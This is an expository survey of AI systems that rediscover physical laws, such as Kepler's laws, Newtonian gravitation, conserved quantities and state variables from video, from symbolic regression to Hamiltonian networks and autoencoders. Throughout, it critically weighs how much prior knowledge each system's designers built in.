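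In a second paper with the same main title, Khoo, Rajiv and colleagues (2023) tried to remove those two advantages. They took the positions and apparent sizes of Mars and the Sun as seen from the Earth in 1601 and 1602, and computed coordinates centred on the Earth, the Sun and Mars. AI Feynman then searched for a formula for the distance between Mars and the Sun from each viewpoint, and the researchers pooled the results on one Pareto front. Seven of the nine formulas on it used coordinates centred on the Sun. One was

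*r* = √(*x*² + 1.178*y*²).

Khoo and colleagues consider this similar in form to the equation of an ellipse, but it is closer to Pythagoras's theorem. Their axes follow the Earth's equator, which is tilted by about 23 degrees from the plane of the Earth's orbit, and Mars's orbit lies close to that plane. For any point in a plane tilted in this way, *r*² is about *x*² + 1.19*y*², whatever path the point follows. The formula is good evidence that Mars stays close to a plane, and almost no evidence about the shape of its orbit. The move to the Sun came from a list of three viewpoints that the designers had written. (SciNet, a neural network covered in a later section, arrived at Sun-centred angles without such a list.)

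The Moon's motion was harder to recover. In *Rediscovering the Lunar Equation of the Centre with AI Feynman*, Shah, Khoo and colleagues (2025) looked for a formula for the difference between the Moon's actual angle along its orbit and the angle *M* it would have if it moved uniformly. The largest term in that formula is approximately 2*e* sin *M*, where *e* is the orbit's eccentricity. They converted hourly positions for 2024 into coordinates in the plane of the orbit and split them into separate cycles.

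| Input | Functions allowed | Typical result |
|---|---|---|
| *M* | All | *M*/(*M*² + *M* + 1) − 0.2 |
| *M* | Trigonometric | −0.4*M* |
| sin *M*, sin 2*M*, sin 3*M* | Trigonometric | 0.1095 sin *M* |

The last result gives an eccentricity of 0.0548, close to the accepted 0.0549. But AI Feynman found the sine only after the researchers had supplied it as a column, and it missed the smaller terms even though sin 2*M* and sin 3*M* were also columns. Shah and colleagues suggest that other disturbances of the Moon's motion, of similar size, hid those terms. The target column also depended on the theory, because they computed the actual angles with Kepler's first and second laws, which imply the equation of the centre. They say a main limitation is that experts must choose the coordinates, and they propose a program that would try many reference frames automatically.

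### Adding the theory as an input

*AI Descartes* (Cornelio, Dash and colleagues, 2021) presents a system of the same name that combines symbolic regression with a theorem prover, a program that checks whether a statement follows from given axioms. For Kepler's third law, the system used data on the masses of two bodies, the distance between them and the orbital period. Its axioms were Newton's law of gravitation, the formula for centrifugal force, the balance of the two forces, and definitions of the centre of mass and the period.

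Symbolic regression proposes several formulas, and the theorem prover tests them. None followed exactly from the axioms, because their constants came from measurements. The system therefore estimates how far each formula is from the one that does follow from the axioms. It also extends the range of each variable tenfold to check whether the formula depends on that variable correctly. For the solar system, it returned *p* = √(0.1319*d*³), which omits both masses. The formula works without them because the Sun's mass is the same in every row of the data and the planets' masses hardly matter. For pairs of stars, where both masses matter, three of the candidates were as follows.

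| Formula for the period (scaled units) | Error on the data | Error against the theory |
|---|---|---|
| A long expression with five terms | 0.0023 | 0.0059 |
| (√*d*³ + *m*₁³*m*₂/√*d*) / √(*m*₁ + *m*₂) | 0.0032 | 0.0038 |
| √(*d*³/(0.9967*m*₁ + *m*₂)) | 0.0058 | 0.0014 |

The third is Kepler's law, apart from a coefficient that should be 1. It fits the data worst, so a search for accuracy alone would have rejected it, and the theory is needed to pick it out. Background knowledge can therefore help when data are few. But using gravitation to find Kepler's law reverses the history, because Newton's theory came later and explained the law. Anyone with these axioms can derive the law without data. The masses may add a further circularity, since astronomers commonly calculate the masses of paired stars by applying this same law to their orbits.

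Cornelio and colleagues assumed that the axioms were complete and correct. Later systems relaxed this assumption. In *Evolving Scientific Discovery by Unifying Data and Background Knowledge with AI Hilbert* (2023), AI-Hilbert derived the third law from axioms that included a false one, which it used data to exclude. In *AI Noether* (2025), Srivastava, Dash and colleagues describe a system that takes a law and an incomplete theory and looks for the axiom that would connect them.

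To see how this can produce gravitation, suppose that two bodies circle their common centre of mass, and that *d*₂ is the second body's distance from it. The force that keeps this body in its circle is

*F* = *m*₂*d*₂*ω*²,

where *ω* is the rate of turning. Kepler's third law gives *ω*² = *G*(*m*₁ + *m*₂)/*d*³, and the definition of the centre of mass gives *d*₂ = *m*₁*d*/(*m*₁ + *m*₂). Substituting both gives *F* = *Gm*₁*m*₂/*d*², which is the law of gravitation for circular orbits. AI-Noether does the equivalent by algebra on polynomials. It combines the law with the known axioms, splits the resulting set of solutions into its simplest parts, and tests whether an equation that defines one of the parts is enough to derive the law.

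AI-Noether recovered each of the five axioms when Srivastava and colleagues removed one at a time, and it succeeded in five of ten cases with two or three missing. In one of those cases, they removed both the gravitation axiom and the axiom that equates gravity with centrifugal force. No remaining axiom contained a gravitational force, so the program returned the inverse-square law for the centrifugal force instead. It can find a missing relation between quantities already in the theory, but it cannot introduce a force that the theory lacks.

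### Masses and gravitation from thirty years of orbits

In *Rediscovering orbital mechanics with machine learning*, Lemos, Jeffrey and colleagues (2022) started with data that contained no masses or forces. They used the positions and velocities of 31 bodies (the Sun, the planets and the larger moons) at half-hour intervals from 1980 to 2013. They trained on the first thirty years and tested on the last three. The data came from NASA's Horizons service, which computes positions from a gravitational model that astronomers have fitted to observations, so the data follow the law of gravitation more smoothly than a telescope record would.

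The method has two stages. The first trains a graph network, a neural network that represents objects as points and their interactions as links. Here it had 31 points and 465 links, one for each pair of bodies, and it worked as follows:

1. Each body gets one adjustable number, which stays the same throughout. The Sun's is fixed at 1.
2. For each pair, a small neural network takes the two numbers and the displacement between the bodies, and produces an arrow that plays the part of a force. The force on the other body is the same arrow reversed, which is Newton's third law.
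3. The program adds up the arrows on each body and divides by the body's number to get its acceleration. This is Newton's second law.
4. Training adjusts the numbers and the small network together until the accelerations match the data. Random rotations of the solar system discourage the network from favouring any direction.

In the second stage, PySR searches for a formula that reproduces the small network's output. Among more than a hundred million candidates, the one with the best score was

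**F** = −*GM*₁*M*₂**r**/*r*³,

which is Newton's law, with **r** as the displacement between the bodies. Lemos and colleagues then put this formula in place of the small network and fitted the masses again. The average error in the masses fell from 9.1% to 1.6%. The formula also predicted orbits better than the network it came from, whose predictions drifted after several months.

The inferred masses are posited quantities, but it was Lemos and colleagues who posited them, by deciding that each body has exactly one relevant number and that this number divides the force. BACON.5 also had a rule for attaching numbers to objects, but its designers did not specify in advance how those numbers would enter the resulting law of motion.

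The program did find something about mass that its designers had not written in. Steps 2 and 3 make each number a measure of how strongly a body resists acceleration, much as in Mach's definition. In the formula from PySR, the same number also determines how strongly the body attracts others. The design allowed these two kinds of mass to agree but did not require it, and classical mechanics does not explain why they do. The large errors in the masses of Mercury and Venus are consistent with this finding. These planets have no moons and barely disturb anything else in the data, so their orbits contain little information about their masses.

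### Good predictions and nonsensical forces

Before training began, people had supplied each of these systems with a large part of the answer.

| System | What people supplied | What it returned |
|---|---|---|
| BACON.1 | Distances and periods; rules for products and ratios | The third law |
| AI Feynman, Mars from Kepler's tables | Sun-centred positions in a plane; sines and cosines | The equation of the ellipse |
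| AI Feynman, Mars from the Earth | Three viewpoints to choose from | A formula for distance in a tilted plane |
| AI Feynman, the Moon | Angles computed with Kepler's laws; sin *M* as a column | The largest term |
| AI-Descartes | Masses, distances and periods; Newtonian axioms | The third law, from pairs of stars |
| AI-Noether | The third law; an incomplete Newtonian theory | The missing axiom |
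| Lemos and colleagues | Orbits; Newton's second and third laws; one number per body | Masses and the law of gravitation |

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, tested a network with much less built in. It was a transformer, the kind of network behind most language models, with 109 million adjustable numbers. It learned to predict the next positions of planets in ten million simulated solar systems. Its predictions for new systems had an *R*² above 0.9999, where 1 is a perfect fit. The researchers wanted to know whether it had also learned Newtonian mechanics.

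Their test, the inductive bias probe, examines how a network generalises from a few examples. It uses the state that determines the outcome under a given theory, which in Newton's theory consists of the relative positions, relative velocities and masses. The researchers made 100 small datasets in which the output depended only on this state, and trained a separate copy of the network further on each. If the network has organised what it learned around the Newtonian state, these copies should give similar answers for orbits in similar states and different answers for orbits in different ones. The probe compares them with a reference model that receives the state directly. The transformer did poorly, often treating very different states alike and very similar states differently.

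Vafa and colleagues then trained the network further to predict the force on a planet. A planet's mass barely affects its own orbit, so the network could hardly infer it from the path. To compensate, they included two correct forces from each test orbit in the training data. The masses do not change within an orbit, so the network only had to work out how force varies with distance. It still failed. When they applied PySR to its predictions, they got a different formula for each of five samples, including *F* ∝ cos(cos(2.19*m*₁)). The same procedure recovered Newton's law all five times from a simple model that had the true state.

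PySR returns a formula even when no simple rule fits, and here it could use sines, cosines and exponentials, so the strange formulas are not laws that the network used. The test does establish that the predictions did not follow the inverse-square law, and it found no other single law that fit them. Vafa and colleagues also gave three language models from 2025 a few force values from each of several orbits, without saying that the values were forces, and most of the predictions were poor. This test was small, and developers have since replaced the models.

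### Which biases lead to Kepler or Newton

*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) traces part of the transformer's failure to how it received positions. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and given every bin its own code. The codes were random at first, so those of neighbouring bins were no more alike than those of distant ones. The network had to learn which bins were close together, and did so only roughly. In its internal codes, a circular orbit looked like a blurred cloud. A network that represents positions this poorly cannot calculate distances accurately, let alone a force that depends on them.

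Liu and colleagues therefore used ordinary continuous coordinates. Small errors then built up until predicted planets fell into the Sun or flew away, but adding noise to the positions during training largely fixed this. They then varied the context, the number of past positions the network can use. To see what the network had learned, they used linear probes, which test whether a weighted sum of its internal numbers matches a chosen quantity.

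| Context | Match with force (*R*²) | Match with the shape of the ellipse (*R*²) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 positions | about 0.9 | about 0.998 |
| 2 positions | about 0.999 | about 0.9 |

The network represented the whole ellipse, as Kepler did, when it was given a long context, but it represented the force at each moment, as Newton did, when it was given only two positions. This shows that the failure Vafa and colleagues found came from a particular design, not from transformers in general.

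The Newtonian result is less surprising than it looks, however. For short time steps, Newton's second law gives

next position ≈ 2 × current position − previous position + acceleration × (time step)².

A network that predicts accurately from two positions almost has to compute something close to the acceleration, since the other terms are simple arithmetic. All the simulated planets orbited the same fixed Sun, so the force per unit of mass depended only on position, and the network had no masses to infer. Linear probes are also a weaker test than the one the transformer had failed. Vafa and colleagues point out that a probe may be able to read several quantities from a network's internal numbers, but it cannot show which of them the network uses.

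The Keplerian network also made better long-range predictions, so anyone choosing between the two by accuracy would have discarded the Newtonian one. Liu and colleagues chose a context of two positions because they knew Newton's equation needs only two, and they knew to look for force. They acknowledge that their probes depend on such knowledge, and that a fully autonomous system would also need a way to search the network for simple relations and write them as laws.

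## Finding conserved quantities in recorded motion

Kepler's law of equal areas means that a planet's angular momentum stays the same while its position and speed change. Angular momentum is a conserved quantity, a function of a system's state that stays constant throughout any motion but can have different values for different motions. For a pendulum without friction, the state is its angle and angular velocity, and the conserved quantity is its energy.

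Looking for such a function is harder than fitting a curve. There is no output column to match, and a candidate *f* only has to satisfy d*f*/d*t* = 0. The number 5 and sin²*θ* + cos²*θ* both do so exactly, and 4.56 + 1/(100 + *θ*²) comes very close because it hardly varies. A search that rewards only constancy and brevity will therefore return a constant. People can also mistake an empty regularity for a law. *Physics by numbers* (Ball, 2009) gives the example of the ratio of lifespan to age at maturity, which is similar across species but turned out to have no fundamental significance.

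### Schmidt and Lipson's pendulums

Schmidt and Lipson (2009), in *Distilling Free-Form Natural Laws from Experimental Data*, proposed a score that excludes trivial answers. Their method, which later became the Eureqa package, has four steps:

1. Cameras track infrared markers on a moving device. The researchers convert the marker positions into variables such as angles, then smooth the data to estimate velocities and accelerations.
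2. Genetic programming builds candidate formulas from these variables, constants, addition, subtraction, multiplication, sine and cosine.
3. The program compares how fast two variables change relative to each other in the data with the ratio that each candidate implies.
4. It returns about ten formulas of different lengths, and the researchers choose one by hand. In their experiments, the exact law always lay where accuracy jumped sharply.

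The third step is easiest to see with a pendulum one metre long. Its angle *θ* changes at the rate *ω*, and *ω* changes at the rate −9.8 sin *θ*. Suppose that at some moment *θ* is 30° and *ω* is 2 radians per second. Then *ω* is changing at −4.9 radians per second squared, and the data give d*ω*/d*θ* = −4.9/2 = −2.45. If a candidate *f* stays constant, the effects of small changes in *θ* and *ω* must cancel, so

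d*ω*/d*θ* = −(∂*f*/∂*θ*) / (∂*f*/∂*ω*).

| Candidate | Predicted d*ω*/d*θ* |
|---|---|
| *ω*² − 19.6 cos *θ* | −9.8/4 = −2.45 |
| *ω*² + *θ*² | −0.26 |
| 4.56 + 1/(100 + *θ*²) | Infinite, because *ω* does not appear |
| 5, or sin²*θ* + cos²*θ* | 0/0, which is undefined |

Only the first candidate matches the data, and it does so throughout the swing. It is the pendulum's energy divided by half its mass, and Schmidt and Lipson report that their program found this formula. When it could not use sine and cosine, the program returned *ω*² + 9.7108*θ*² − 0.7042*θ*⁴, which approximates the cosine with a polynomial.

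Without the minus sign in the prediction, the formula that fits is *ω*² + 19.6 cos *θ*. This is proportional to the pendulum's Lagrangian, which is its kinetic energy minus its potential energy. Physicists derive equations of motion from a Lagrangian, but it does not stay constant during the swing. Schmidt and Lipson changed the signs in the score to look for different types of law.

They applied the method to one and two spring-mounted carts on an air track, a pendulum, and a double pendulum, in which a second arm hangs from the first and the motion can become chaotic. The results depended heavily on which data the program received.

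| Data supplied | Law returned |
|---|---|
| Pendulum, positions only | The equation of a circle |
| Each device, positions and velocities | Energy laws: Hamiltonians (total energy) and Lagrangians |
| Single cart or pendulum, with accelerations added | The equation of motion, equivalent to Newton's second law |
| Double pendulum, fast chaotic motion only | Approximate conservation of angular momentum |
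| Double pendulum, slow motion only | Approximations that hold for small angles |
| Double pendulum, both kinds of motion | The exact energy law |

The double pendulum's angular momentum is approximately constant only at high speeds, when gravity has little effect on it. Finding the exact energy law took 30 to 40 hours on 32 processor cores.

### How much physics the score contained

Schmidt and Lipson wrote that their program found these laws "without any prior knowledge about physics, kinematics, or geometry". The review *Discovering Causal Relations and Equations from Data* (2023) repeats the claim. Hillar and Sommer (2012), in *Comment on the article "Distilling free-form natural laws from experimental data"*, argue that the claim appears to be false.

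They first show that the score published for systems with more than two variables cannot have produced the results. For two variables *x* and *y*, the published formula computes the candidate's prediction as

(∂*f*/∂*y* + ∂*f*/∂*x* · d*x*/d*y*) / (∂*f*/∂*x* + ∂*f*/∂*y* · d*y*/d*x*),

and takes the values of d*x*/d*y* and d*y*/d*x* from the data. The top line is d*x*/d*y* times the bottom line, so the whole expression equals d*x*/d*y* whatever *f* is. Every candidate gets a perfect score. Schmidt and Lipson had worked through the calculation for the double pendulum's energy and taken the agreement as confirmation.

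Hillar and Sommer then infer which score the program probably used. For a position *x* and its velocity *v*, it would reward formulas that satisfy

*v* ∂*f*/∂*x* + (d*v*/d*t*) ∂*f*/∂*v* = 0.

Energy satisfies this condition because of Hamilton's equations, a nineteenth-century reformulation of mechanics that derives a system's motion from its energy. If we reverse the sign and use the usual formula for kinetic energy, the condition becomes Newton's second law. On this reading, the designers had already built the physics into the score. Hillar and Sommer suggest doing this explicitly, using one score based on Hamilton's equations and another based on the corresponding equations for Lagrangians.

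The objection is stronger for some results than for others. For a single pendulum or cart, the left side of the condition is d*f*/d*t*, so the condition is just the definition of *f* staying constant. The accelerations come from the recording, and no law of mechanics is needed. The objection is stronger for the Lagrangian results. A Lagrangian is not constant, so a search for constants gives no reason to reverse the sign, and someone has to know that formulas of this type are worth having. The objection is also stronger for systems with several moving parts. Conservation then requires only that the terms for all the parts add up to zero, but the reconstructed score requires the terms for one position and its velocity to cancel by themselves. Energy in Hamilton's form passes this test, but the total momentum of two carts joined by a spring is constant and still fails it.

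*Science* rejected Hillar and Sommer's comment. They had circulated an earlier version, *On the article "Distilling free-form natural laws from experimental data"* (2009), and the bibliography that lists it also records a rebuttal by Schmidt from the same year. Even if the score was neutral, the claim of no prior knowledge is too strong, because Schmidt and Lipson turned marker positions into the angles of two arms and supplied sine and cosine. They also acknowledged that supplying velocities biased the program towards energy laws and supplying accelerations biased it towards force laws.

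### Counting conserved quantities with AI Poincaré

Liu and Tegmark (2020), in *AI Poincaré*, separate the question of how many conserved quantities a system has from the search for their formulas. They treat each state as a point in a space with one dimension per variable. A mass on a spring has two variables, position and velocity, so its states lie in a plane. But its energy is fixed, so the mass only ever visits the points on one closed curve. Each independent conserved quantity removes one dimension in this way, and therefore

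number of conserved quantities = number of variables − dimension of the surface that the trajectory fills.

Constants do not add to the count, because they exclude no states, but the count can still include uninteresting quantities. Liu and Tegmark point out that in a video, the brightness of a pixel that stays black is a conserved quantity.

To measure the surface's dimension, the program moves a recorded state in a random direction and trains a neural network to move it back. The new position doesn't reveal how far the state moved along the surface, so the network learns to undo only the movement off it. After thousands of repetitions, the returned points are spread along the surface but hardly at all off it. The program then counts the directions in which the points have almost no spread. The random steps must be larger than the noise and smaller than the scale on which the surface curves.

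Liu and Tegmark tested the method on simulated data from five systems, and it gave the right number of conserved quantities for each. They then used AI Feynman to look for the formulas and found 10 of 13.

| System | Variables | Conserved quantities | Formulas found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mass on a spring | 2 | 1 | 1 of 1 |
| Planet around a fixed sun | 4 | 3 | 2 of 3 |
| Double pendulum | 4 | 1 | 1 of 2 (small angles only) |
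| Particle in a magnetic mirror | 4 | 1 | 1 of 1 |
| Three bodies under gravity | 12 | 6 | 5 of 6 |

The double pendulum has two entries in the last column because Liu and Tegmark looked separately for its exact energy and for a small-angle approximation. Two of the three failures were this exact energy, which Schmidt and Lipson had recovered from a real device, and the energy of the three bodies.

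The method assumes that a trajectory eventually fills all of the surface it can reach. When both arms of the double pendulum start at about 65°, the motion repeats, so the trajectory fills only a curve and the count of conserved quantities rises from one to three. Liu and Tegmark use such changes to find unusual behaviour. For example, they slightly altered the inverse-square law, which made the long axis of a planet's orbit turn slowly. The program detected that the direction of the axis was no longer conserved over many orbits.

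*AI Poincaré 2.0* (Liu, Madhavan and Tegmark, 2022) removed the assumption by starting from the system's differential equations, which give the program much more information. If **f** is the direction in which the state moves, *H* is conserved exactly when ∇*H* · **f** = 0, where ∇*H* is the direction in which *H* increases fastest. The program trains several networks to meet this condition and penalises them for learning the same quantity. A separate search through short formulas found 16 of 20 known conserved quantities, including some for waves.

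### Networks that conserve energy by construction

A Hamiltonian neural network reverses the task by assuming that a conserved quantity exists and using it to predict motion. Greydanus, Dzamba and Yosinski (2019), in *Hamiltonian Neural Networks*, train a network that takes positions *q* and momenta *p* and returns a single number *H*. They compute the motion from Hamilton's equations,

d*q*/d*t* = ∂*H*/∂*p* and d*p*/d*t* = −∂*H*/∂*q*,

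and adjust the network until these rates match the data. It follows that

d*H*/d*t* = (∂*H*/∂*q*)(∂*H*/∂*p*) − (∂*H*/∂*p*)(∂*H*/∂*q*) = 0.

This holds for any function *H*, so even an untrained network conserves its own *H*. Training can make *H* resemble the real energy, but the network doesn't discover that *H* stays constant. In Greydanus and colleagues' test on Schmidt and Lipson's pendulum recordings, for example, the network's predictions roughly conserved energy, even though the real pendulum gradually lost it to friction. On two simulated bodies attracting each other, where energy really is constant, the network's energy error was several orders of magnitude smaller than an ordinary network's.

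*Lagrangian Neural Networks* (2020) applies the same idea to Lagrangians, which can be used without knowing the correct momenta in advance. But a Lagrangian that predicts well may not be the textbook one. *Learning Relativistic Geodesics and Chaotic Dynamics via Stabilized Lagrangian Neural Networks* (2026) notes that one system can have several Lagrangians that are not simple variants of each other, although its network learned the textbook Lagrangian of the double pendulum, up to a scale factor.

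Better predictions may not come from conserving energy. *Deconstructing the Inductive Biases of Hamiltonian Neural Networks* (2022) attributes the advantage mainly to a simpler assumption, that velocity is the rate of change of position, so the network only has to learn the acceleration. That assumption also holds for systems with friction. *Improving Hamiltonian Learning through Local Energy Decomposition* (Li, Yang and Allen-Blanchette, 2026) points out that a network can obey Hamilton's equations and still represent the energy inaccurately, because such networks favour smooth functions and miss fine detail.

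### Learning symmetries and invariants in 2025 and 2026

Some recent programs look for symmetries as well as conserved quantities. A symmetry here is a change that turns every possible motion of a system into another possible motion, which is close to what Jantzen called a dynamical symmetry. Emmy Noether proved in 1918 that, for a broad class of physical systems, continuous symmetries correspond to conservation laws. For example, energy is conserved if the laws do not change with time. *Discovering Symmetries of ODEs by Symbolic Regression* (2025) searches for explicit formulas for the symmetries of differential equations.

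*Data-driven Discovery of Lie Symmetries and First Integrals with Latent ODEs* (Wiemann and Melchior, 2026) describes a program that takes recorded states or video and jointly learns new coordinates, a rule for how they change, the symmetries of that rule and a conserved quantity. A penalty on functions with no slope prevents the program from choosing a constant as the conserved quantity. The program found the expected number of symmetries in six simulated systems, and its conserved quantities had rank correlations of at least 0.978 with the true ones. The design strongly favours coordinates in which every motion is a circle at constant speed, which suits pendulums and other repeating systems. The researchers also used known energies to convert the program's numbers into physical units. Unlike the quantity learned by a Hamiltonian network, this one can fail to stay constant on new data. The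 quantity learned from a frictionless pendulum drifted by 13 times the noise level on a damped pendulum, compared with 1.6 times on a new frictionless run.

Ray (2026), in *From Data to Laws*, aims mainly to avoid false discoveries. Ray's program accepts a formula only if it is nearly constant within each trajectory and varies enough between trajectories. It found a law in all four simulated systems that Ray classed as having one and reported none in the other five. The absence of laws in those five is hard to interpret, because they include the double pendulum, which conserves energy unless it has friction. Ray also chose the form of the search for each system. For the predator–prey model, where every rival method failed, Ray supplied the logarithms that appear in its conserved quantity. In *Automated Discovery of Conservation Laws via Hybrid Neural ODE-Transformers* (Doshi, 2025), a transformer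 proposes the formulas and a separate program checks them against learned dynamics.

Even a formula that passes such checks may hold only for the states in the data. *From Flow-Box Invariants to Global Conservation Laws* (Adriazola, Kevrekidis and colleagues, 2026) builds on a theorem that any smooth system with *d* variables has *d* − 1 independent conserved quantities in a small enough region around any state where it is moving. They exist because one can label each path by the point where it enters the region, and the labels stay constant along the path. The double pendulum has four variables and therefore three conserved quantities locally, but in general only its energy is conserved over the whole range of motion. The paper's program enlarges the region step by step and tracks how many conserved quantities remain.

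### Finding E and finding energy

For a single pendulum, energy is defined by a formula in the angle and velocity that the program received. The square of the energy also stays constant, so the data do not single out that formula. Physicists prefer the energy itself partly because the total energy of two separate pendulums is the sum of their individual energies, which is not true of the squares. Liu, Madhavan and Tegmark write that this additivity, along with an origin in the symmetries of space and time, separates physical conservation laws from other constants of motion. The distinction matters, for example, for a spring whose motion dies away. Its state spirals inwards, and a combination of the spiral's angle and radius stays constant, but that number only identifies which spiral the spring is on.

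Schmidt and Lipson partly generalized their results beyond a single device. They fitted the double-pendulum law to 100 simulated pendulums with different masses and arm lengths, then used a second search to express its coefficients in terms of those masses and lengths. They also started the double-pendulum search with terms from the laws of simpler devices, such as squared velocities. This cut the search time to 7 or 8 hours, so parts of an energy formula can help with a new problem. But they had supplied the masses and matched the variables of one device to those of another, and they acknowledged that people still had to interpret the equations.

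The concept of energy matters most when the sum of the known terms does not stay constant. A one-kilogram pendulum on a one-metre arm, released from 60°, starts with 4.9 joules more than it has at rest. After friction stops it, the mechanical formula shows only a loss. A physicist expects to find the missing 4.9 joules as heat in the pivot and the air, enough to warm a gram of water by about 1.2 °C. Chemical reactions can be included in the same total, and burning a gram of sugar releases roughly 16,000 joules. Energy in this sense includes a rule for adding new terms, with conversion factors that have to agree across very different experiments.

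None of these programs found that rule. A Hamiltonian network predicts that energy is conserved even when there is friction, while Wiemann and Melchior's program correctly detects a violation but goes no further. Neither has temperature among its variables or a way to request it. The concept-building program in *AI-Newton* (2025) extends an energy law from one experiment to others, but all of its experiments are mechanical.

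## Learning hidden variables from raw measurements and video

A video of a pendulum does not record the angle directly. At 128 by 128 pixels and three colours, each frame consists of 49,152 numbers, but the angle and angular velocity are enough to predict the motion. Physicists call these state variables, a set of quantities that describes a system's state completely and without redundancy. People supply the state variables for most discovery programs, and the review *Discovering Causal Relations and Equations from Data* calls identifying them the "main core problem" of equation discovery.

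The usual tool for finding hidden variables is an autoencoder, a neural network with a narrow layer in the middle. One half, the encoder, turns the input into a few numbers, and the other half, the decoder, reconstructs the input from those numbers alone. Training adjusts both halves to make the reconstruction accurate, so the narrow layer has to keep whatever distinguishes one input from another. The numbers in that layer are called latent variables, and they are candidates for state variables. To capture motion as well as appearance, designers often train the decoder to predict a later frame. They then give the encoder two consecutive frames, because a single frame of a pendulum shows where it is but not which way it is moving.

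### SciNet and the orbits of the Earth and Mars

Iten, Metger and colleagues (2018), in *Discovering physical concepts with neural networks*, added a question to this design. Their network, SciNet, compresses observations into latent variables, and the decoder uses these and the question to produce an answer. The latent variables therefore need to hold only the information needed to answer the questions.

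In one test, SciNet was given 50 simulated positions of a damped pendulum and had to predict its position at a later time. The damping and the spring constant, which sets the frequency, varied from run to run. Of SciNet's three latent variables, one came to track the damping, another tracked the spring constant, and the third stayed almost constant. The data did not include the damping or the spring constant. SciNet inferred both from their effects on the motion, so they are posited quantities, like the cooling rates in Jantzen's example.

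In another test, a free particle hit a second particle on a rotating rod. From the free particle's path after the collision, SciNet had to predict where the rotating one would go. Both masses were 1 kilogram and the rod was 1 metre long, so conservation of angular momentum reduces to

*ω* − *v* = *ω*′ − *v*′,

where *ω* is the rod's angular velocity, *v* is one component of the free particle's velocity, and the primes mark values after the collision. The question reveals *v*′, so a network that has stored *ω* − *v* can work out *ω*′. SciNet's single latent variable did track this total. But the designers had fixed the masses and posed a problem in which exactly one number was missing, and they had provided one place to store it.

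In the best-known test, SciNet received the angles of the Sun and Mars as seen from the Earth on one date and had to predict the same angles week by week. It had two latent variables and could only add a fixed constant to each at every step. After training, its errors were below 0.4% of a full circle. Each latent variable was a combination of the angles of the Earth and Mars as seen from the Sun, which the data did not contain directly.

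The restriction on the weekly step explains most of this result. Iten and colleagues simulated planets that move in circles at constant speed, so the angles seen from the Sun grow by the same amount every week. Mars's angle seen from the Earth changes by varying amounts, and even runs backwards when the Earth overtakes Mars. A network that may only add constants is therefore almost forced to use the Sun-centred angles. The Earth's angle seen from the Sun was also almost in the data already, since it differs by 180 degrees from the Sun's angle seen from the Earth.

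The two angles SciNet found fit an Earth-centred picture as well as a Sun-centred one. The arrow from the Earth to Mars is the sum of an arrow from the Earth to the Sun and an arrow from the Sun to Mars. Adding them in that order gives Copernicus's picture, and reversing the order gives a simple version of Ptolemy's, in which Mars rides on a small circle whose centre travels around the Earth. Both pictures use the same two steadily growing angles and make the same predictions. SciNet found a much simpler description of the motion, but it had no way to represent Copernicus's claim about which bodies go around which.

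### Coordinates that make the equations simple

Champion, Lusch and colleagues (2019), in *Data-driven discovery of coordinates and governing equations*, allowed more complicated rules of motion by placing SINDy, the method that selects terms from a library, inside an autoencoder. The program is trained to reconstruct the measurements accurately, to find an equation that predicts how they change, and to keep that equation's coefficients small. During training it also deletes terms with small coefficients, as SINDy does. This training favors coordinates in which a short equation works.

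To test this, the researchers hid the Lorenz system in 128 measurements, each of which mixed its three variables and their cubes. They trained the network ten times from different random starting points. Two runs produced equations with seven terms, the correct number. Two had ten terms, one had eleven, and five had fifteen or more. All ten fitted the data well, and the ten-term models fitted best. Champion and colleagues highlighted a seven-term model because it was shorter. One of its equations was

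d*z*₃/d*t* = −7.1 − 2.7*z*₃ − 3.1*z*₁*z*₂,

where the original has d*z*₃/d*t* = −2.67*z*₃ + *z*₁*z*₂. Rescaling the variables and shifting *z*₃ by a constant brings the whole model into the Lorenz form, with similar coefficients apart from an arbitrary scale. The researchers could find that conversion because they knew what they were converting to.

On simulated video of a pendulum, the method found the right equation in five of ten runs. On a spiral wave, it produced a linear oscillation model and a nonlinear model with about the same error. In every case, people had set the number of latent variables and the library of terms in advance. The method also needed almost noise-free data, a weakness that *A Robust SINDy Autoencoder for Noisy Dynamical System Identification* (2026) addresses by adding a denoising step.

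Udrescu and Tegmark, who also created AI Feynman, found coordinates without a library in *Symbolic Pregression* (2020). They used simulated videos of a rocket moving in front of a fixed background. An extra network predicted each latent point from the previous two, and training penalised nonlinear rules. In one test, Udrescu and Tegmark warped every frame as if filmed through a distorting lens. The latent coordinates still came out unwarped, because straight coordinates gave the simplest rule and the encoder and decoder could absorb the distortion.

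At first the network reduced its prediction error by shrinking all the latent values towards zero, so the researchers had to measure the error relative to the distance moved. The network also tended to get stuck with a map of the rocket's positions that was folded over on itself. The researchers gave it five latent dimensions so that the map had room to unfold, then kept the two that mattered.

Stretching, slanting or rotating the axes of straight coordinates leaves the rule just as linear, so linearity alone can't determine the axes. To choose them, Udrescu and Tegmark compared five kinds of motion: free flight, gravity, a magnetic field and two kinds of spring-like force. They converted the coordinates learned from each motion to a common set, then used AI Feynman to find an equation for each motion in those coordinates. They then adjusted the axes, mainly to minimise the total length of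 the five equations. Turning the axes by 45 degrees would have simplified the gravity equation by removing one component of the acceleration, but the effect on the other equations outweighed this gain. The simplified equations matched the laws behind the videos, apart from a change of scale and some error in one coefficient. Combining the experiments determined coordinates that one experiment could not, which is good evidence that the coordinates are useful beyond a single dataset. However, the researchers themselves chose to prefer linear rules and to use exactly two past positions.

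### Counting the variables in a video

Chen, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Discovering State Variables Hidden in Experimental Data*, tried to find the number of state variables as well as the variables themselves. They used videos of nine systems. The obvious approach is to narrow the middle layer until predictions fail, but training broke down long before the layer reached the right size. They therefore worked in three steps:

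1. They trained a network to predict the next two frames from the previous two, with a middle layer much wider than necessary.
2. They treated the layer's values for each pair of frames as a point in a space of many dimensions. The points lie on a surface with as many dimensions as the system has state variables, and the program estimates that number from how closely the points are packed.
3. They trained a second autoencoder to compress the wide layer into exactly that many numbers, which they called neural state variables.

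The second step bases its estimate on how quickly the number of neighbours around a point grows with distance. If points are spread evenly over a flat sheet, doubling the radius around one of them takes in four times as many neighbours. In a solid block it takes in eight times as many, and in *d* dimensions 2*ᵈ* times as many. The program measures this growth around every point and averages the results, which need not be whole numbers. Chen and colleagues report the following estimates for systems with a known answer.

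| System | Known number | Estimate | Rounded to an even number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circular motion, simulated | 2 | 2.19 | 2 |
| Spiral wave, simulated | 2 | 2.16 | 2 |
| Single pendulum, simulated | 2 | 2.05 | 2 |
| Double pendulum, filmed | 4 | 4.71 | 4 |
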